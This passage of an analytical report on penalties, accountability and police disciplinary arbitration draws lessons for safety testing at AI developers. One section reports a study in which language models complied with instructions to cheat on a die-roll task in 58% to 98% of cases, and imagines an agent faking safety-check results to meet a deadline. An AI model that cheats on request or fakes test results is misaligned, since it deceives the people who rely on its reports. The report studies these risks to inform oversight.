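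One reason for the difference may be that Friesen told the students the exact odds. In an office, nobody knows the odds, and people may ignore a risk as small as 1%. If so, a developer that almost never audits would gain little by threatening dismissal instead of a lost bonus. An audit that finds a missing test before release also gives staff a chance to run it, a benefit that Friesen's experiment left out.

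### When a penalty makes things worse

In Friesen's experiment, a bigger fine always led to more compliance. In *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a field study at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, a small fine reduced compliance. Some parents collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. The researchers recorded late arrivals for twenty weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late, while the other four introduced no fine.

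Late arrivals at the six centres rose over the next few weeks to about twice their earlier level. The fine ended in the seventeenth week, but parents kept arriving late as often as they had while it was in force. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had previously felt they were imposing on the teacher, and that the fine put a low price on the extra time.

The parents were customers and, unlike employees, could not be dismissed. A large enough fine would presumably have made them arrive on time. The study is therefore a warning about small, fixed penalties for rules that people already follow out of consideration or professional pride. If a developer deducted $200 from an engineer's bonus for each late safety report, some engineers might decide that an extra week was worth $200. They would be much less likely to treat dismissal as a fee for lateness.

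Falk and Kosfeld (2006) found a related problem with control in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. In their laboratory experiment, one participant, the agent, received 120 points and decided how many to give up for another participant, the principal, who received two points for each one given up. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a low minimum, such as 5 or 10 points, or leave the agent free. On average, agents gave less when the principal set a minimum. With the lowest minimum, 5 points, they gave roughly half as much as they did when free.

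A minimum raises the contribution of anyone who would otherwise have given nothing, but it reduced the average contribution because many agents had been willing to give much more than 5 points and took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Kessler and Leider (2012) found that a minimum often does not lower contributions if both sides have agreed to it.

The experiment most resembles safety work that no checklist can cover. A developer can require ten hours of testing for dangerous behaviour, but it also relies on testers to keep going when something looks odd. If they take the rule to mean that their managers expect only the minimum, they may stop at ten hours. The loss of goodwill matters less for a step that has to happen every time, such as running a fixed test before release, because the developer needs only the minimum.

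### Answering for the process or for the outcome

These experiments vary how likely or heavy a penalty is. Psychologists have also compared holding people accountable for how things turned out (outcome accountability) with holding them accountable for how they made the decision (process accountability). Suppose a reviewer approves a model that later helps someone commit a crime. Under outcome accountability, the reviewer answers for the crime. Under process accountability, the reviewer is at fault only if they failed to read the test results, look into the anomalies or record the reasons for approval. A reviewer who approved a harmless model without opening the file would also be at fault under process accountability.

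Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on process and outcome accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They found that process accountability tends to make people weigh alternatives more evenly, while outcome accountability tends to make them defend what they have already done. In an experiment by Simonson and Staw (1992), for instance, participants chose a product to receive extra marketing money, learned that it had done badly, and then divided a second budget. Those who had to answer for their decision process put less of the new money into the product they had chosen than those who had to answer for the results.

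The same thing could easily happen before a launch. A manager who has promised that a model is safe, and will be blamed if it isn't, has a reason to explain away a worrying test result. If the manager is held accountable for how they handle that result, explaining it away would itself count as a violation.

According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and process and have a legitimate reason to ask. If people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. If they learn only after committing to a decision that they must explain it, they tend to justify it.

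Many disciplinary systems don't meet these conditions, because the investigation starts after the decision and the employee usually knows what the boss wanted. A tester who answers to an executive with a fixed launch date could become less honest as the penalties increase, because agreeing with the executive is safest. The research supports having reviewers from outside the launch team ask for written reasons before the release.

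Under process accountability, people can follow a poor process perfectly and still release a dangerous model. They may also put more effort into documents that look careful than into the testing itself. Still, process accountability is suited to preventing rare disasters, because penalties imposed only after harm occurs deter hardly anyone in such cases.

### Giving the task to an AI

Staff at AI developers increasingly direct AI agents instead of doing tasks themselves, and this may change how honest they are. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, on how delegating to AI affects honesty. Most used a standard honesty test in which participants roll a die, report the result and earn more for a higher number.

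When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others told a machine how to report for them, either by writing explicit rules, choosing the examples it would learn from, or setting a general goal on a scale from maximizing accuracy to maximizing profit. Participants who set a goal cheated most, and only 12% to 16% of them were honest.

Setting a goal lets someone profit from cheating without asking for it. Moving a dial toward profit feels more like a preference than writing a rule that turns every three into a six, which is plainly a lie. A manager who tells an agent to "get the safety checks finished by Friday" may be in a similar position, because if the agent fakes a result, the manager gets the release on time without having ordered the fakery.

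The researchers also tested whether people and language models would follow instructions to cheat. When participants wrote instructions to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied in 25% to 40% of cases, even though refusing cost them money, while language models complied in 58% to 98%, depending on the model. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on cheating in that particular task, placed in the user's own instructions. General appeals to ethics were less effective. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the rates may now be quite different. The finding that people are willing to set goals that invite cheating is likely to hold for longer.

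This affects how a safety policy could assign blame. A rule against falsifying test records would catch an engineer who typed a false entry, but it might miss one who gave an agent a tight deadline and avoided checking its work. A developer could instead require staff to instruct each agent to report failed and unfinished tests, and keep a record of the instructions. An auditor could then detect a breach without proving what the engineer had intended. Köbis and colleagues did not test whether the prospect of punishment would make people more honest when they delegate.

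### From the laboratory to an AI developer

The stakes in these experiments were small. Friesen's students could lose at most $20 in the round that counted, and the parents in Haifa paid less than $3. An engineer facing dismissal may lose a year's pay and a large amount of stock. People may dislike risk more when they have more to lose, which would make Friesen's result stronger at a developer. They may also try much harder to hide a breach, which Friesen's students couldn't do.

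Most of the studies were also short. Friesen's sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes. If Staats and colleagues had stopped after a year and a half, they would have reported that monitoring kept getting more effective. A developer that tests a new audit for one quarter could make the same mistake.

The acts were also easy to observe. A dispenser records that somebody used it, but not whether they cleaned their hands properly. Automated tests at an AI developer leave a log, but the search for unexpected behaviour mostly doesn't, so strict monitoring of the tests might draw effort away from the search.

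The largest gap concerns appeals. In Friesen's experiment, every fine stood, and inspectors never fined a student who had complied, so the chance of proving a breach and the share of the penalty that survives appeal were both 100% in the expected-sanction formula. Researchers could cancel half of the fines at random in a laboratory, which would be a useful test of how people respond to a known reversal rate. But a real appeal depends on the evidence, the contract and the arbitrator, and it can take months, during which the employee's colleagues know only that the punishment is in doubt.

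## What happens to police discipline when it goes to arbitration

In June 2014 a Seattle police officer, Adley Shepherd, punched a handcuffed woman in the back of a patrol car and fractured the bone around her eye. The city fired him in 2016, an arbitrator ordered it to take him back in 2018, and the litigation lasted until September 2021. Few cases last that long, but most appeals of American police discipline follow roughly the same route up to the arbitrator's decision. Researchers have studied hundreds of the written decisions, called awards, that arbitrators issue in these appeals. The awards are the best available evidence on *s*, the term in the expected-sanction formula for the share of a penalty that survives appeal.

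### From complaint to award

Rushin (2021) uses Shepherd's case to explain the procedure in *Police Arbitration*, a study of disciplinary appeals across the United States. Shepherd went to a house after a call about threats and arrested Miyekko Durden-Bosley, who was drunk and denied threatening anyone. As he pushed her into the patrol car, she kicked him in the face. About two seconds later he punched her, and the car's camera recorded it.

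Seattle's Office of Professional Accountability opened an investigation almost immediately. In many departments, an internal affairs unit investigates, under rules that limit how it can question officers. Some union contracts delay the interview, some let the officer see the evidence first, and some bar investigators from acting on anonymous complaints.

If the investigators find wrongdoing, the department holds a hearing before it dismisses the officer. It has to give the officer written notice of the charges, explain the evidence and listen to the reply. This hearing can be brief if the officer can get a full one later. Shepherd brought experts who thought the punch was justified. He also argued that the department was treating him more harshly than other officers, partly because he is Black.

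The police chief then decides. Kathleen O'Toole, Seattle's chief at the time, found the experts unconvincing because they had confused what the Constitution allows with what the department's stricter policy allows. She also gave weight to a ten-day suspension from 2009, when Shepherd had released a domestic violence suspect who went home and murdered his roommate. She fired Shepherd in November 2016, nearly two and a half years after the punch.

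Shepherd's union contract let him appeal to an arbitrator. Departments and unions usually choose one by alternate striking, in which they take turns crossing names off a list of, say, seven until one remains. In an earlier study of 656 departments, Rushin found that 54% used arbitration with this kind of selection. Seattle instead used a three-member board. The union chose one member, the city chose another, and the third was a neutral arbitrator from a pool approved by both sides. In practice the neutral arbitrator had the deciding vote.

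In about 70% of the departments in Rushin's earlier study, the arbitrator hears the whole case afresh, whereas an appeal court normally accepts the facts that a trial court found. The department has to prove its case again, usually by showing that the violation more likely happened than not, though some contracts require stronger proof. Shepherd's board sat for five days in June 2018.

The arbitrator can't increase the penalty, so an officer risks little by appealing. In November 2018 the majority of Shepherd's board replaced his dismissal with a fifteen-day unpaid suspension and ordered the city to reinstate him with back pay, minus whatever he had earned elsewhere.

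### The seven questions

Shepherd's board had to decide whether the city had just cause to fire him. Most police contracts don't define just cause in detail, so arbitrators often use a test that one of them, Carroll Daugherty, wrote in 1964, or something close to it. It asks:

1. Did the employer warn the employee about the likely consequences?
2. Was the rule reasonably related to running the organization safely and efficiently, and to what the employer could properly expect of the employee?
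3. Did the employer try to find out whether the employee had broken the rule before punishing them?
4. Was the investigation fair and objective?
5. Did it produce substantial proof?
6. Does the employer apply its rules and penalties evenly to everyone?
7. Does the penalty fit the seriousness of the offence and the employee's record?

The city did well on the first five. Judge Coburn summarized the board's reasoning in *City of Seattle v. Seattle Police Officers' Guild*, a later court ruling on the case. Nobody seriously disputed that the investigation was fair. The board found that the rule against hitting handcuffed people was clear and that Shepherd had broken it, though it called the question close. He could have stepped back, used the car door as a shield or asked the other two officers for help.

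The board objected to the penalty. It found no record of Seattle dismissing an officer for non-lethal force, which counted against the city on the sixth question. On the seventh, it noted that Shepherd was in pain, had tried to calm the situation and had perhaps acted by reflex. It also heard from a training officer who taught recruits to hit back as hard as they could if somebody hit them, and who had never been told to stop. The board did not excuse the punch on these grounds, but it treated the training as a reason for a lighter penalty. An engineer whose manager had taught the whole team to tick the box for a broken safety test would have much the same argument for a lighter penalty.

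O'Toole had also been disturbed that Shepherd would not admit to a mistake. The board thought an honest but mistaken belief should not count heavily against him, especially since several colleagues shared it.

The city challenged the award in court, and Judge John McHale cancelled it on 16 August 2019, according to the City of Seattle's *Durkan, Holmes Statement on Judge's Order Overturning Reinstatement of Officer Adley Shepherd* (2019). KING 5, a Seattle television station, reported that McHale found such lenient discipline violated public policy against excessive force. Coburn and the Court of Appeals agreed. Courts do not review an arbitrator's factual findings, so they accepted the board's findings about the punch and objected only to the result. They held that the city had a duty to discipline officers sufficiently for excessive force, and that fifteen days fell so far short that the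 award could not stand.

The Washington Supreme Court refused to hear the union's appeal in a short order, *City of Seattle v. Seattle Police Officers' Guild* (2021). PubliCola (2021), a Seattle news site, reported that this ended the litigation. More than seven years had passed since the punch, and Shepherd stayed fired. Rushin describes a judge's reversal of an award like this as very rare, and the reasoning may not apply to other kinds of misconduct. The reversal relied on an unusually explicit public policy against police violence, in a city that had already promised the federal government to reform its use of force.

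### What 624 awards show

Rushin collected 624 awards from 2006 to 2020, written by more than 200 arbitrators in at least 28 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia. Of these, 512 came from a commercial Bloomberg database and 112 from Minnesota's mediation bureau, which publishes its awards. Rushin recorded the alleged misconduct, the penalty before and after arbitration, and the arbitrator's reasons for any change.

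Arbitrators reduced or overturned the discipline in 327 cases (52%). They ordered departments to rehire 154 of the 333 officers who appealed their dismissals (46%). They also shortened or cancelled 157 of 257 suspensions (61%) and reduced or overturned 16 of 34 lesser penalties, such as reprimands and demotions (47%). The average suspension fell from 10.3 days to 5.2, a cut of about 49%.

Some reinstated officers returned with full back pay and a clean record, but others lost months of pay or signed a "last chance" agreement, under which another violation could end their career. Counting every reinstatement as a complete reversal therefore overstates how much arbitrators reduce discipline.

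Arbitrators often gave more than one reason for a change:

| Reason for reducing or overturning discipline | Awards | Share of the 327 |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty was disproportionate | 211 | 64.5% |
| The evidence was too weak | 126 | 38.5% |
| The department made a procedural mistake | 97 | 29.7% |

Procedural mistakes were the only or main reason in just 42 awards. For deterrence, the most important figure is how often an appeal helped a guilty officer. If every award gave at least one of the three reasons, between 104 and 201 of them relied on proportionality alone, meaning the arbitrator accepted that the officer had broken a rule and that the department had proved it properly. So between about a third and three fifths of the successful appeals reduced the punishment of officers who had done what the department accused them of.

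In one such case, in Fairfield County, Ohio, a video showed an officer choking a man in custody without justification. The arbitrator thought the officer deserved discipline but considered dismissal excessive given the officer's long career and several commendations. Elsewhere, an arbitrator reinstated a state trooper who had cheated on an exam, citing the trooper's "impeccable" record.

Dishonesty is the offence most like faking a safety test, and it came up in 144 of the 624 cases. Arbitrators reinstated 56 officers whose departments had accused them of significant dishonesty. One had allegedly copied a judge's signature onto a warrant application. Another gave false information about overtime, and the arbitrator reduced the dismissal to a ninety-day suspension. But arbitrators also upheld some dismissals, including that of an officer who falsified several accident reports.

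Lax enforcement of a rule can protect an officer who breaks it, even one with a long disciplinary record. One officer in Florida City had 14 written counselings, 22 reprimands and 8 suspensions before he left a man in a cell for nine hours despite an order to release him. The mayor fired the officer. The arbitrator called the conduct gross negligence but reinstated him, largely because the city had rarely enforced its rule that officers check on prisoners every thirty minutes and had not punished others similarly. A developer with a just cause contract would face the same difficulty if it ignored skipped tests for years and then dismissed somebody for skipping one.

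Earlier studies found similar rates. The political scientist Mark Iris found that arbitrators in Chicago and Houston cut police discipline roughly in half. In Houston, arbitrators upheld 480 of the 899 days of suspension that police chiefs imposed between 1994 and 1998. Tyler Adams (2016) found that arbitrators overturned 46.7% of 92 dismissals. Adams's result supports Rushin's less than it seems to, because it comes from the same Bloomberg database that supplied most of Rushin's awards. Iris's studies are more independent, because they cover individual cities and an earlier period.

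### How much punishment survives

Rushin's 46% reversal rate covers only cases that an arbitrator decided, so it isn't the chance that a fired officer gets the job back. Some officers never appeal because they expect to lose, and others settle first. The Philadelphia Inquirer listed 169 disciplinary cases in the city between 2011 and 2019, 75 of which the two sides settled before arbitration.

Washington Post reporters gathered records from 37 agencies over ten years and found that about 24% of all fired officers got their jobs back on appeal. That is compatible with arbitrators reinstating 46% of the officers who reach them if about half of fired officers took their cases to arbitration. This estimate is rough because the samples differ and some officers probably returned through settlements.

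The national figure also averages over large local differences. The Post found that San Antonio had to rehire 31 of 44 fired officers, Denver 21 of 31 and Philadelphia 44 of 71.

For penalties short of dismissal, the best evidence comes from the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Disciplinary Grievance Procedure for Chicago Police Department Members* (2021), which covered 370 disciplinary appeals that ended between November 2014 and December 2017. None concerned dismissals, which in Chicago went to a separate Police Board. The appeal reduced or eliminated the discipline in 78% of cases.

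That is well above Rushin's rate, partly because it includes settlements, in which the department agreed to a lighter penalty. These settlements also regularly removed the violation from the officer's record, so if the officer broke the same rule again, it would look like a first offense.

But officers appealed only about 52% of the penalties they could have, and the 370 cases made up only about 39% of all sustained cases. Multiplying each share by 78% gives the proportion of penalties that changed. The table below shows what remained, assuming penalties that nobody appealed did not change.

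| Punishments counted | Measure | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 333 dismissals decided by arbitrators (Rushin) | Officers not reinstated | 54% |
| 92 dismissals decided by arbitrators (Adams) | Officers not reinstated | 53% |
| All dismissals at 37 agencies (Washington Post) | Officers not rehired | 76% |
| 257 suspensions decided by arbitrators (Rushin) | Days of suspension | 51% |
| Suspensions in Houston, 1994–1998 (Iris) | Days of suspension | 53% |
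| 370 appealed penalties in Chicago (Chicago Office of Inspector General) | Penalties unchanged | 22% |
| All penalties that Chicago officers could appeal | Penalties unchanged | 59% |
| All sustained cases in Chicago | Penalties unchanged | 70% |

An officer deciding whether to break a rule can't know whether the case would reach an arbitrator, so the relevant figure is the share of all penalties that survive, including those never arbitrated. By that measure, about three quarters of dismissals and at least 70% of Chicago's sustained penalties survived. The Chicago figure understates what survived, because many of the penalties that changed were reduced rather than cancelled.

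Without appeals, the developer in the earlier example had to detect more than 8.3% of skipped tests to deter an engineer who gains $20,000 by skipping one. That threshold would rise to about 11% if 76% of dismissals survived appeal, and to about 15.5% if only 54% did. Appeals that overturned dismissals as often as police arbitration does would therefore make deterrence noticeably harder, but a modest increase in auditing could offset them.

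Even with the larger denominators, reversal rates can misstate arbitration's effect on discipline. A chief who expects an arbitrator to reinstate an officer may suspend the officer instead of dismissing them, and an investigator may not pursue a weak case. A count of reversals leaves out those decisions. Conversely, a chief who thinks a ten-day suspension is right may impose twenty days, expecting the arbitrator to halve it, and the reversal rate then overstates how much arbitration weakens discipline.

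### Whether the arbitrators are to blame

Adams argues that police departments are often responsible for reinstatements. In the 92 awards, arbitrators commonly cited inadequate investigations, lack of proof, and mitigating circumstances in the officer's file. Better preparation would presumably keep some of these dismissals from being overturned. One Philadelphia union leader joked that the gap in experience between the union's lawyers and the city's was like a professional basketball team playing a grade school. Rushin thinks the possibility that cities lose because they underinvest in investigations deserves serious study.

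Some of the cases support Adams. In 2017 an arbitrator overturned the dismissal of a Detroit officer who had never had a chance to answer the allegations. In another case, a department traced an email that broke its rules to an officer's home internet connection, but the arbitrator found that this did not prove the officer, rather than someone else in the house, had sent it. An AI developer investigating a suspicious edit to a test log could easily make the same mistake.

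But better investigations would not meet every objection to arbitration. Plass (2021) points out in *Police Arbitration and the Public Interest* that arbitrators have no legal obligation to consider the public interest when they assess discipline. They decide whether the employer treated the employee fairly under the contract, and they can use procedural discretion to exclude incriminating evidence. This may be reasonable for a warehouse worker who is often late, but when the employee is an armed police officer, the people most at risk from a mistaken reinstatement have no part in the hearing. The same objection would apply to arbitration over disciplining an engineer who tests whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

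A San Antonio case shows how arbitration can go wrong. The city fired an officer after a 2009 complaint of excessive force and another complaint that the officer had offered to release a man in custody if he would fight. An arbitrator reduced the dismissal to two thirty-day suspensions and a last chance agreement. The officer's car camera later recorded the officer making the same offer to another man. The city fired the officer again, and a second arbitrator reduced the penalty to a forty-five-day suspension. The suspensions may have deterred other officers, but the city could not use dismissal to keep this one away from the public.

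The rule against raising penalties would lower the average penalty even if every arbitrator were perfectly accurate. Suppose two officers each deserve a ten-day suspension, but their department gives one five days and the other fifteen. If both appeal, the arbitrator can lower the fifteen days to ten but can't raise the five, so the average falls from ten days to seven and a half. A department that is too lenient as often as it is too harsh will therefore look too harsh after arbitration.

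Critics sometimes compare arbitrators with appeal courts, which overturn a far smaller share of decisions. Federal appeal courts reversed 6.6% of criminal appeals in the year to June 2018, and about 12% of state criminal appeals succeeded in 2010. But these courts mostly look for legal errors, and they hear cases after a trial in which a judge controlled the evidence. An arbitrator may be the first neutral person to hear the officer's side. How often a neutral person *should* disagree with a police chief depends on how good the chief's decisions are, which Rushin's data can't show.

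### Do arbitrators split the difference?

The main argument against the arbitrators is that the way they get work encourages them to compromise. Both sides have to accept an arbitrator, and either can reject one who rules against it too often. Iris argues that arbitrators therefore have an interest in appearing impartial, which is easiest if they give each side about half of what it wants. This can happen without dishonesty, since the pressure may be unconscious and strict or lenient arbitrators may simply get fewer cases.

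Many arbitrators depend on repeat business. One arbitrator appears 21 times in Rushin's sample and another 19 times. The work is more concentrated in Chicago, where three arbitrators handled 90% of the completed arbitrations that the inspector general reviewed. Shepherd's award also looks like a compromise, since the union's representative and the city's each agreed with part of it and dissented from the rest.

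A success rate near half is weak evidence that arbitrators compromise, though. The union has little reason to pay for a hearing when an officer is obviously guilty and the penalty is normal, and the city has good reason to settle when the department's case is hopeless. That leaves the disputes that could go either way, and each side would win about half of them even if arbitrators never considered whether they would be hired again.

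The suspensions offer a slightly better test of whether arbitrators split the difference. An arbitrator who did so in every dispute would shorten nearly every suspension by about half. In Rushin's sample, arbitrators left 100 of the 257 suspensions unchanged and removed about 1,300 days from the other 157, or a little over eight days each. If those 157 were of average length, about ten days, arbitrators removed roughly four fifths of each one on average. That looks more like deciding for one side or the other than compromising. Arbitrators may still have favoured the union in one case and the city in the next, and the calculation would change if the suspensions they shortened were unusually long.

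If officers are as cautious as Friesen's students, arbitrators who uphold some suspensions and cancel others weaken deterrence less than arbitrators who halve every one. An arbitrator who wants to compromise on a dismissal can reduce it to a suspension, but however long the suspension is, the officer can then return to the job, so the dismissal no longer prevents further misconduct there.

Rushin concludes that the awards are consistent with the compromise theory but do not prove it. Rushin also cites research on international business disputes that found little sign of arbitrators splitting the difference. Those arbitrators also want to be hired again, so an interest in future cases doesn't necessarily lead to compromise.

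### Changing the procedure

In 2020, after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd, Minnesota changed how it chooses arbitrators for police discipline. The state now appoints six arbitrators, who must complete training on subjects such as racism and implicit bias, and assigns them to cases in rotation, alphabetically by last name. The union and the department may not negotiate over the choice. Because neither side can strike an arbitrator for an unwelcome decision, the arbitrators no longer have a direct incentive to compromise, although they still depend on the state to reappoint them.

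The reform makes it possible to test the compromise theory. If striking caused the compromises, awards should become more varied and perhaps harsher under the new system. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 170 awards from each period to reliably detect a fall in the reversal rate from 50% to 35%. Rushin found 112 Minnesota awards over about fifteen years, or seven or eight a year. At that pace, collecting 170 under the new rules would take more than twenty years. Rushin wrote within months of the change, too early to measure its effect.

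Oregon limited what arbitrators can decide rather than who can serve as one. Under its 2020 law, departments and unions negotiate a table of penalties, called a disciplinary matrix, with a range for each kind of misconduct. If the arbitrator agrees that the officer committed the misconduct and the chief's penalty is within the range, the arbitrator can't reduce it. Officers can still dispute that they committed the misconduct.

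A rule like Oregon's could have a large effect because so many successful appeals concern the penalty. The share of successful appeals in Rushin's cases would have fallen from 52% to between 20% and 36% if the rule had applied to all of them, every original penalty had been within the range, and the rule had blocked only the awards that relied on proportionality alone. The real effect would probably be smaller, because unions bargain over the ranges and can ask for low ones. Arbitrators who think a penalty is unfair might also become more willing to find the evidence insufficient.

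A matrix would have made Shepherd's case simpler. The board agreed that he had broken the rule, so the only remaining question would have been whether the range for striking a handcuffed person included dismissal. Both sides would have settled that in advance, when nobody knew which officer it would affect. An AI developer could do the same without a union or a state law by publishing a range of penalties for skipping a test and a heavier one for faking a record, and applying both to managers as well as engineers. This would also answer the first of the seven questions, since nobody could claim to be surprised by the penalty.

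Some cities have gone further and let elected or appointed officials make the final decision. In Buena Park and Oxnard, California, and Peoria, Arizona, the arbitrator's opinion is only advisory. Murrieta, California, sends appeals to the city manager, and a police spokesman told the Boston Globe that the city had never had to rehire an officer it had fired. This may be because Murrieta dismisses officers carefully, because it dismisses very few, or because its city manager rarely disagrees with the chief. If the manager rarely disagrees, an officer fired for embarrassing the city might not get a fair appeal.

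Chicago's inspector general recommended less drastic changes, including a larger pool of arbitrators and a yearly review of their decisions. The police department agreed to six of the eight recommendations, but the city declined to create an accessible collection of its arbitration awards. Without one, officers and supervisors have little way of learning which penalties arbitrators uphold, and a chief who loses a case can't easily learn from similar cases that other chiefs won.

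## Studies of whether discipline changes police behaviour

An arbitrator who halves an officer's suspension may not change how that officer, or anyone who hears about the case, behaves. Several studies have examined what officers do after discipline, mostly using records from Chicago and Florida, and their findings conflict.

Discipline could prevent misconduct by deterring the officer it falls on, by deterring colleagues who hear about it, or by taking the officer off the street. When an AI developer cancels an engineer's bonus for skipping a safety test, the penalty achieves far more if two hundred colleagues also become more careful than if only that engineer does. Dismissing the engineer can't improve that engineer's work for the company, so any benefit has to come through the colleagues or the replacement.

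All of these effects are hard to measure. Departments tend to punish officers after an unusually bad spell, and bad spells often end by themselves. Schanzenbach (2022), in *Policing the Police*, also found that Chicago officers commit less misconduct as they gain experience. A simple comparison of an officer's record before and after punishment would wrongly attribute both improvements to discipline. An officer who has moved to a desk, or who stops getting out of the car, will also attract fewer complaints, which could look like better behaviour.

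### Effects on the punished officer

Rozema and Schanzenbach (2023), in *Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct?*, studied how Chicago officers behaved after investigators sustained a civilian's allegation against them. They found strong evidence that a sustained allegation reduced the officer's later misconduct, and no sign that desk duty or officers withdrawing from their work explained the reduction. They concluded that the officers had probably improved, partly because of the oversight and partly because they worried about promotion, pay and good assignments.

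In *The Impact of Internal Oversight on Arrest and Use of Force* (Mikdash 2023), misconduct is measured by later civilian allegations that investigators did not sustain. Investigators sustain very few complaints, and unsustained ones are still informative. Schanzenbach cites a review in Philadelphia, where investigators sustained less than 2% of complaints about excessive force. A research brief from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research reports that Chicago officers who switched districts attracted as many allegations as before, so the allegations seem to depend more on the officer than on the neighbourhood. *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests*, another study of Chicago, found that officers with a lot of recorded misconduct were 31% more likely than officers with none to make arrests that ended in a "not guilty" verdict.

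If officers mainly worry about promotion and assignments, a misconduct finding on their record may matter more to them than a suspension. An appeal that halves a ten-day suspension but leaves the finding in place would then weaken deterrence only a little. The Chicago settlements that removed violations from officers' records could weaken it much more. An AI developer could use the same incentive without dismissing anybody, by counting proven safety violations against people in promotion decisions.

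Mikdash got a very different result in another large American city, which the police department did not allow the study to name. The city's call takers must send the nearest officer on the beat to each emergency call, so an officer under investigation can't choose quieter calls. Mikdash linked calls from 2014 to 2016 to the first complaint against each of 776 officers. The study compared the same officers' calls shortly before and after the complaint, and also compared investigated officers with colleagues who had not been investigated.

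Neither comparison showed a change in how often calls ended in an arrest or in the use of force. For arrests, the estimates ruled out a fall of more than about 4%. For force, the main estimate ruled out only a fall of more than 25%, but a version using about a year of calls on each side of the complaint ruled out a fall of more than 12%. Officers were as likely as before to go out on at least one call a day, and the calls were no less serious, so desk duty wasn't hiding an effect.

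Mikdash then looked separately at complaints that investigators sustained and at each common penalty: counselling, training, written reprimands and suspensions. None of them appeared to change officers' behaviour. After complaints that led to a suspension, arrests were 24% higher and use of force was 10% higher, but Mikdash treats neither difference as evidence of an effect. If a 24% difference is compatible with no effect, the estimate is too rough for readers to conclude much about suspensions.

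The study is also a doubtful test of punishment for violence. Investigators sustained 52% of the 776 complaints, or about 400, but only 1% of those, perhaps four cases, concerned excessive force. Most of the complaints appear to have come from inside the department and concerned matters such as dereliction of duty or gossiping. Almost two thirds of the sustained complaints led to counselling, and it isn't surprising that counselling officers for this kind of misconduct did not change how often they used force.

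Mikdash measured changes from the day of the complaint, but investigators took about 60 days on average to reach a finding. The estimates for suspensions therefore mostly show what happened when an investigation began rather than when the officer lost pay.

Mikdash notes the disagreement with Rozema and Schanzenbach, but both results could be right. The Chicago officers had been held to account for mistreating civilians, and Rozema and Schanzenbach then counted complaints from civilians. An officer who becomes more polite would attract fewer complaints without making fewer arrests or using less force. Mikdash also found slight evidence that discipline over civilian complaints changes behaviour. The few officers with a sustained civilian complaint made 17% fewer arrests, though that result was only weakly significant and they used force as often as before. On this reading, discipline can change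 the kind of conduct it punishes but has little effect on anything else. If so, an AI developer that reprimanded engineers for late paperwork would do little to make them test models more thoroughly.

An investigation may affect an officer before any punishment. In Chicago, investigators usually needed a sworn statement from the person complaining, and according to the Northwestern brief they dismissed just over half of civilian allegations for lack of one. Some supervising investigators were better than others at getting these statements, and complaints reached them more or less at random. *Strengthening Police Oversight* (Jordan and Kim, 2022) used this to compare officers who were otherwise much alike. Those whose cases went to the more persistent supervisors received fewer new complaints in the first three months of the investigation.

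Three months is a short time, and the officers knew they were being watched, much like the hospital staff who washed their hands more often while they wore badges. Being assigned to a persistent supervisor also led officers to make more arrests before a public scandal over policing and fewer afterwards. Jordan and Kim concluded that oversight can improve conduct in ordinary times but may backfire when scrutiny is already intense.

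### Effects on colleagues

It is harder to show that punishing one officer deters others. Mikdash compared investigated officers with their colleagues, so the study couldn't have detected this effect. If an investigation made everyone in the department equally more careful, there would have been no difference between the two groups.

Bocar Ba and Roman Rivera studied events that affected many Chicago officers at once. According to their abstract in the Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*, a list of research that uses the institute's database of complaints against Chicago police, memos from the police union prompted officers to monitor their own behaviour. Serious complaints then fell significantly, while crime and officers' effort did not change. After a major scandal, both complaints and crime rose, which Ba and Rivera attribute partly to officers doing less police work.

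The effect of the memos suggests that a whole workforce can become more careful without anyone losing their job. But the memos came from a union, which officers may trust more than they trust their managers. The study also doesn't show whether a colleague's suspension would have had the same effect.

The effect of discipline on an officer's colleagues is easier to isolate in Tokyo, because Japanese officers usually resign after public discipline, even for something minor, and any later change at their station must then come from the people who remain. Otsu (2025), in *Misconduct, Metrics, and Motivation*, followed 96 Tokyo police stations from 2013 to 2023 and compared them before and after newspapers reported that one of their officers had been disciplined.

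In the year of the report, the station solved more thefts, especially burglaries, and recorded fewer crimes. Both changes raised its clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes it solves. The gains involved mostly minor offences and did not last. Otsu attributes them to the station chief, whose chance of promotion falls after a subordinate's misconduct and partly recovers if the station's figures improve. Changes in how often citizens reported crimes did not explain the pattern.

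Otsu measured performance, not misconduct, so the other officers may have behaved no better. Similarly, at an AI developer, the manager of an engineer who has just lost their job over a faked test might respond by getting more tests marked as complete, whether or not the tests were any good, because senior executives can see how many are complete.

*Complaints about Police Misconduct Have Adverse Effects for Black Civilians*, a study of monthly records from New York City, reports that officers stopped fewer people after complaints from White civilians and more people after complaints from Black civilians. The increase followed only complaints against White officers, depended on the officers knowing about the complaint, and occurred in stops where they had more discretion. This pattern is consistent with retaliation against other civilians, but monthly totals can't prove it.

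### What happened when Florida deputies could unionize

A court ruling in Florida made it possible to test how a whole force responds when discipline becomes harder to impose, which research on individual officers can't show. The state's city police could bargain collectively from 1968, but most county sheriffs' deputies, who do similar work, could not. In January 2003 the Florida Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that deputies had the same right.

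*Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct* (Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport, 2018) compared 58 sheriffs' offices with city police departments, which the 2003 ruling did not affect, from 1996 to 2015. It counted violent incidents in a state database of serious misconduct, such as assault, excessive force, domestic violence and sexual offences. In most cases, the officer's own agency had already sustained the allegation. The two groups followed similar trends before 2003, so the ruling was the most likely reason for any later divergence.

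The researchers estimate that bargaining rights raised violent incidents at sheriffs' offices by about 40% relative to city departments. Their standard error implies a range from roughly 10% to 79%. Violent incidents were rare, so a 40% increase amounts to one extra incident every five years at a typical office with 210 officers.

The averages behind this estimate show where the difference came from:

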